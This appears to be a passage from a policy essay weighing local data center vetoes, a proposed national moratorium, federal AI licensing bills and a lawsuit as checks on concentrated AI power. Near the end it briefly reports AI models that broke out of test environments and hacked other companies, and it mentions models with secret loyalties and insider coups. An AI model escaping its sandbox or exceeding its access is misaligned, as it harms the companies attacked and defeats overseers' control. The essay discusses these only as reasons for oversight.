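| Share of new US compute lost | Time until the rest of the world catches up |
|---|---|
| 6 percent | 27 years |
| 20 percent | 7.7 years |
| 50 percent | 2.7 years |

In late 2025, opposition was on course to remove roughly 6 percent of planned projects, which would hardly affect the race. Losing 50 percent would affect it a great deal, but that would require something like a national moratorium. If the lost projects moved abroad instead of disappearing, the rest of the world would catch up sooner.

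The table probably exaggerates the threat from any one authoritarian state. "Everyone else" includes Canada and Finland, and a company that builds there is still subject to courts and elections. US export controls also restrict China's access to the best chips, so its main constraint may be chips, whereas Virginia's may be land and permits. But compute is only one measure of strength, and a country that builds factories and power plants faster could gain in other ways.

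The race argument therefore supports some reforms more than others. It supports faster power lines, which could free many gigawatts at once and which utilities must also build for hospitals and homes. It gives much less support to West Virginia's ban, since one county's refusal would barely change the world's total compute. It gives almost no support to the rule that an unlawful federal approval stays in effect, at least when the project is a detention center.

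If the United States wants to win the AI race to keep the strongest AI under a government that courts and voters can restrain, weakening courts and voters to get there faster defeats part of the purpose. But if an authoritarian rival pulled ahead, a county's right to refuse a data center wouldn't protect it from that rival. The sensible course is to remove the delays that hold back the most capacity and protect the checks that constrain those in power. In December, Congress could have passed the transmission reforms without telling judges to leave unlawful approvals in place.

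## Direct public control of AI as an alternative to local vetoes

A county board can refuse to permit a data center, but it can't inspect the AI models inside or decide who may use them, as Congress could. In 2026, members of Congress proposed a national halt to data center construction and several bills to control the most capable models directly. A good national rule might restrain AI companies better than hundreds of local refusals, but the government enforcing it may also need checks on its power.

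### Five tests

A check on concentrated AI power should ideally be:

1. Independent: the people it restrains can't easily appoint, dismiss or pay off those who use it.
2. Aimed: it limits the power in question and spares projects that have nothing to do with it.
3. Informed: those who use it can find out what they need to know.
4. Costly: it can take away enough to change what a company or government does.
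5. Hard to waive: no single official can set it aside for a friend.

The scores below are rough judgments. The last two rows describe proposals, and assume that Congress enacts something close to the current bills.

| Check | Independent | Aimed | Informed | Costly | Hard to waive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land ownership | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Litigation | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
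| Local votes | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| National moratorium | Partial | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial |
| Licensing or auditing | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak |

Land ownership is the most independent of these checks, because thousands of owners decide separately and answer to no official. But owners control land, not AI models, and may not know who wants to buy their land, as in Mason County, Kentucky. Some owners there refused to sell, but this did little to hinder the company because others were willing. Governments in many states would struggle to take a farm for a private data center campus, but they can usually take a strip of it for a power line.

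Judges are independent of the companies, and federal judges keep their jobs whatever the president thinks of them. Litigation is a poorly targeted check on AI power because most cases are about groundwater or a late newspaper notice. A court can order the parties to hand over documents, though mostly ones that bear on the alleged error. The effect of a legal defect on a project varies widely. A defective notice helped stop all 37 data centers of the Prince William Digital Gateway, while a defective NEPA study no longer suspends a federal approval. No president can waive the right to sue, but Congress narrowed it with a single act in December.

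Local votes are only partly independent, because voters are hard to buy but their officials may talk to a developer in private for a year, as they did in Hermantown, Minnesota. Voters can target the largest campuses with a size cap, which makes their veto a little more precise than a landowner's. A part-time board has almost no way to learn what a tenant's models do. Its refusal can cost a company billions of dollars or next to nothing, depending on whether another site has electricity available. A state legislature can also override every town at once.

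### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers. It would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

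The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would define a site as an AI data center if its owner or operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale," a phrase the bill doesn't define. A site would also qualify if it can draw more than 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or server racks that take at least 20 kW each. Adjacent sites with the same owner or operator would count as one, so a company couldn't avoid the 20 MW threshold by dividing its campus into 19 MW buildings.

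All construction and upgrading of such sites, including work already under way, would have to stop on the day the bill became law. The bill has no exemption like the one Maine's governor wanted for the old paper mill in Jay.

Building could resume only after Congress passed legislation that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended the halt. The legislation would have to require federal approval of AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. New data centers couldn't raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs. Affected communities would need the power to approve or reject them, which few residents have now.

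The bill resembles a town's refusal, but it would apply nationwide and includes demands that no town could make. AI companies couldn't play one county off against another. They would also have trouble moving abroad, because the bill would ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

The moratorium would mainly change what happens when Congress does nothing. At present, companies benefit from gridlock because they can keep building under fairly light rules. Suppose a company's business is worth 100 with construction and no new rules, 80 with construction and strict licensing, and 30 during a moratorium. The company now has a reason to oppose licensing, but under a moratorium it would have a reason to lobby for licensing, which would raise its value from 30 to 80. It would still prefer a law that simply ended the moratorium, and the bill could not stop a later Congress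 from passing one. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so 41 senators could usually block a repeal that offered nothing in return.

But the moratorium itself would need those 60 votes and a president's signature, and a coalition that large could probably pass licensing directly. Supporters might reply that legislators can agree on a halt more easily than on the details of a licensing system. In one June poll, people who favored a moratorium outnumbered those who opposed it three to one.

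By Carnegie's estimates, a halt would cost the companies billions of dollars for each gigawatt delayed by a year. The halt is only partly aimed at concentrated power, because it would leave existing computers with their current owners. Congress is harder to capture than a county board, but AI investors spend heavily on congressional elections. Congress would also be better informed than a county, because the Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each site's finances, energy use and land deals, though not on the site's AI models.

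Enforcement looks weak. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and hold up future permits. But the text sets no penalty for building anyway and gives no one outside the government an express right to sue. A president who disliked the law might ignore it, as two administrations did with the law on TikTok.

The Cato Institute objects that a federal halt would override towns that want the tax revenue and would involve Washington in decisions about individual plots of land. It thinks AI policy should largely be federal but that data centers are a local matter. But neither a town's consent nor its refusal can settle the question for people elsewhere. Still, the bill would stop communities from approving data centers until every affected community had gained the power to reject them.

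The bill has little chance of passing soon. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it in March as unlikely to advance in either chamber. It has since gained one important ally in Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who has called for a national moratorium. If the bill hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

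### What a halt would miss

Some people who fear advanced AI also oppose the bill. They point out that existing data centers would keep running, and that companies could invest in getting more out of the computers they have. A year's halt might then delay the most capable models by only a few months, and Congress could easily waste that time. When construction resumed, a rush of new computers might make models suddenly more capable.

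The bill would stop upgrades to data centers as well as new construction. Its definition of a data center includes the server racks, so owners probably couldn't replace old chips with better ones. The halt would last until Congress acted, rather than ending after a year. But the bill wouldn't limit improvements in algorithms, and a leader could still misuse today's models.

The same critics worry that if voters come to see AI safety as a left-wing cause that depends on exaggerated claims about water, Republicans may reject better rules along with the moratorium. But opposition to data centers was never confined to the left. The bill's findings are mostly quotes from AI executives and scientists about lost jobs and the danger to humanity, with no mention of water. The bill also hasn't stopped Republicans from working on AI rules. In November, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah joined two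 Democrats in proposing some of the strictest yet. One Republican is weak evidence, and nobody knows how many would have joined if Senator Sanders had never mentioned data centers.

### Arguing about buildings while the products spread

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders applaud people who organize against data centers but call that organizing just a starting point. They worry that the dispute obscures what AI companies want. US companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data centers this year, and the market for business software is roughly twice that size. Schneier and Sanders say the companies want to capture that market, and then much of the value of law, medicine and teaching, and would rather argue about how fast they build than about whether their products belong in a classroom.

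Schneier and Sanders also think local campaigns do best against early, speculative proposals that developers might never have built anyway. Their remedies include public financing of election campaigns and a tax on AI computing. The tax would apply to computers in finished buildings, which a moratorium does not affect.

They don't show that companies welcome the local fights, but their main point holds either way. A company that loses to a town on noise, water and taxes can still sell its models to every school district in the state.

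Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that the time a moratorium gives a town does little good unless officials use it to gather data, demand transparency and work with residents and companies. Estimates of data centers' effects vary widely because researchers can't see the companies' figures. Brookings calls for audits or reporting requirements, and for protections for electricity customers that go beyond voluntary pledges.

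These measures would make local decisions better informed, but they would mostly monitor the building. A company could file complete and accurate reports on its water use and still give its chief executive sole access to a dangerous model.

### Bills to control the models

A license or an audit can cover a model wherever it runs, including in a data center that got its permits years ago. As of December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious bills of this kind before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

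Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Maloy and the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. Testing before internal use would help guard against the insider coups that Forethought describes. The draft would also let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI development.

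Even so, the bills aim mainly at disasters. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as a model contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. Monopolies and slow losses of workers' bargaining power aren't single incidents, so licensing gets only a partial score for aim. Congress could improve the score by telling evaluators to look for secret loyalties and to record who uses the strongest models.

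Licensing would give regulators good information because evaluators would examine the models themselves, but they would have to keep up with the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a required evaluation is only as binding as the agency's capacity allows. It adds that, with about five leading developers to watch, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. Blocking a release would also cost the company the revenue from its newest model everywhere at once.

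Independence is harder to secure, because companies can help write the rules that bind them and the regulator would work for the president. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a draft that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers as much weaker than FRONTIER. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and a president might want the secretary to block a model from a company he disliked while clearing an ally's. Licensing is therefore a poor safeguard against waivers for favored companies. It would restrain the government's own use of AI only if the law covered that use and someone outside the executive branch could enforce it.

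Governments already exercise some direct control over AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The White House can impose such a requirement faster than Congress can, but it can also withdraw it as quickly.

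### A lawsuit against the developers

On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits allege that the companies have broken the state's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

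This case is about the AI itself, unlike most of the data center cases. The nonprofits say that it injured them by forcing them to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a 2024 case about abortion pills. But in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted one from a medical association suing an insurer under the same state law, so the nonprofits may well have standing to sue.

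Winning would be much harder. A judge may hesitate to order five companies to stop work under a general business law, and their competitors could continue even if the judge did. The suit also concerns catastrophic harm and loss of control rather than who holds power over AI, so a company that made its models safe enough could presumably resume building them, however powerful the company became.

### Keeping local vetoes until the rules work

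Congress has debated a similar trade over state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) wrote that the Great American AI Act, a draft from earlier in the year, was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained that the July version of FRONTIER would override state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relied on would take years to set up. All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place.

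The same gap would open if Congress traded local vetoes for a licensing law. Under SAFE, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the world's compute keeps tripling every year, it will grow about fivefold over those 18 months. About four-fifths of the compute running when the new rules began would therefore have come online after the law passed.

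That matters less for a license than for a zoning rule. Once a data center is finished, the town can no longer refuse it, but a regulator can still test the models inside. Local opposition was also on course to remove only about 6 percent of planned projects in late 2025. Keeping the vetoes for another two years would therefore give modest protection with modest drawbacks.

Congress could also tie the two together by overriding local bans only for companies with a valid license, and only after the evaluators had started work. Companies would then want the regulator to open on time. The proposed Special Compute Zones would similarly trade faster permits for better security. But Congress shouldn't restrict lawsuits against the government as part of the bargain, because a license from the president's appointees does little to restrain the president.

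### Do the local fights help?

Masley fears that voters who get a moratorium will think nobody needs to regulate the models. Congress's record in 2026 gives this some support. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The December permitting act, by contrast, did address data centers' effect on electricity bills. Perhaps that is just an easier subject, since regulators have been dividing up the cost of power lines for a century.

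The evidence that local fights help is just as indirect. Hashim and colleagues write that politicians went from vague statements to serious bills within a few months, and voters in 40 of 41 local contests restricted data centers during the same period. But the three sponsors of SAFE gave other reasons for acting, and none of them mentions data centers in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Jacobs cites models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, and Beyer cites recent incidents and expert warnings.

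Local groups might have more influence on AI policy if they asked for it. Senator Sanders has already moved in that direction. By September he also wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A group that has just won a ballot measure has volunteers, a mailing list and the attention of its state legislators. In Ohio or Michigan, such a group could ask those legislators for a law like California's without waiting for Congress.
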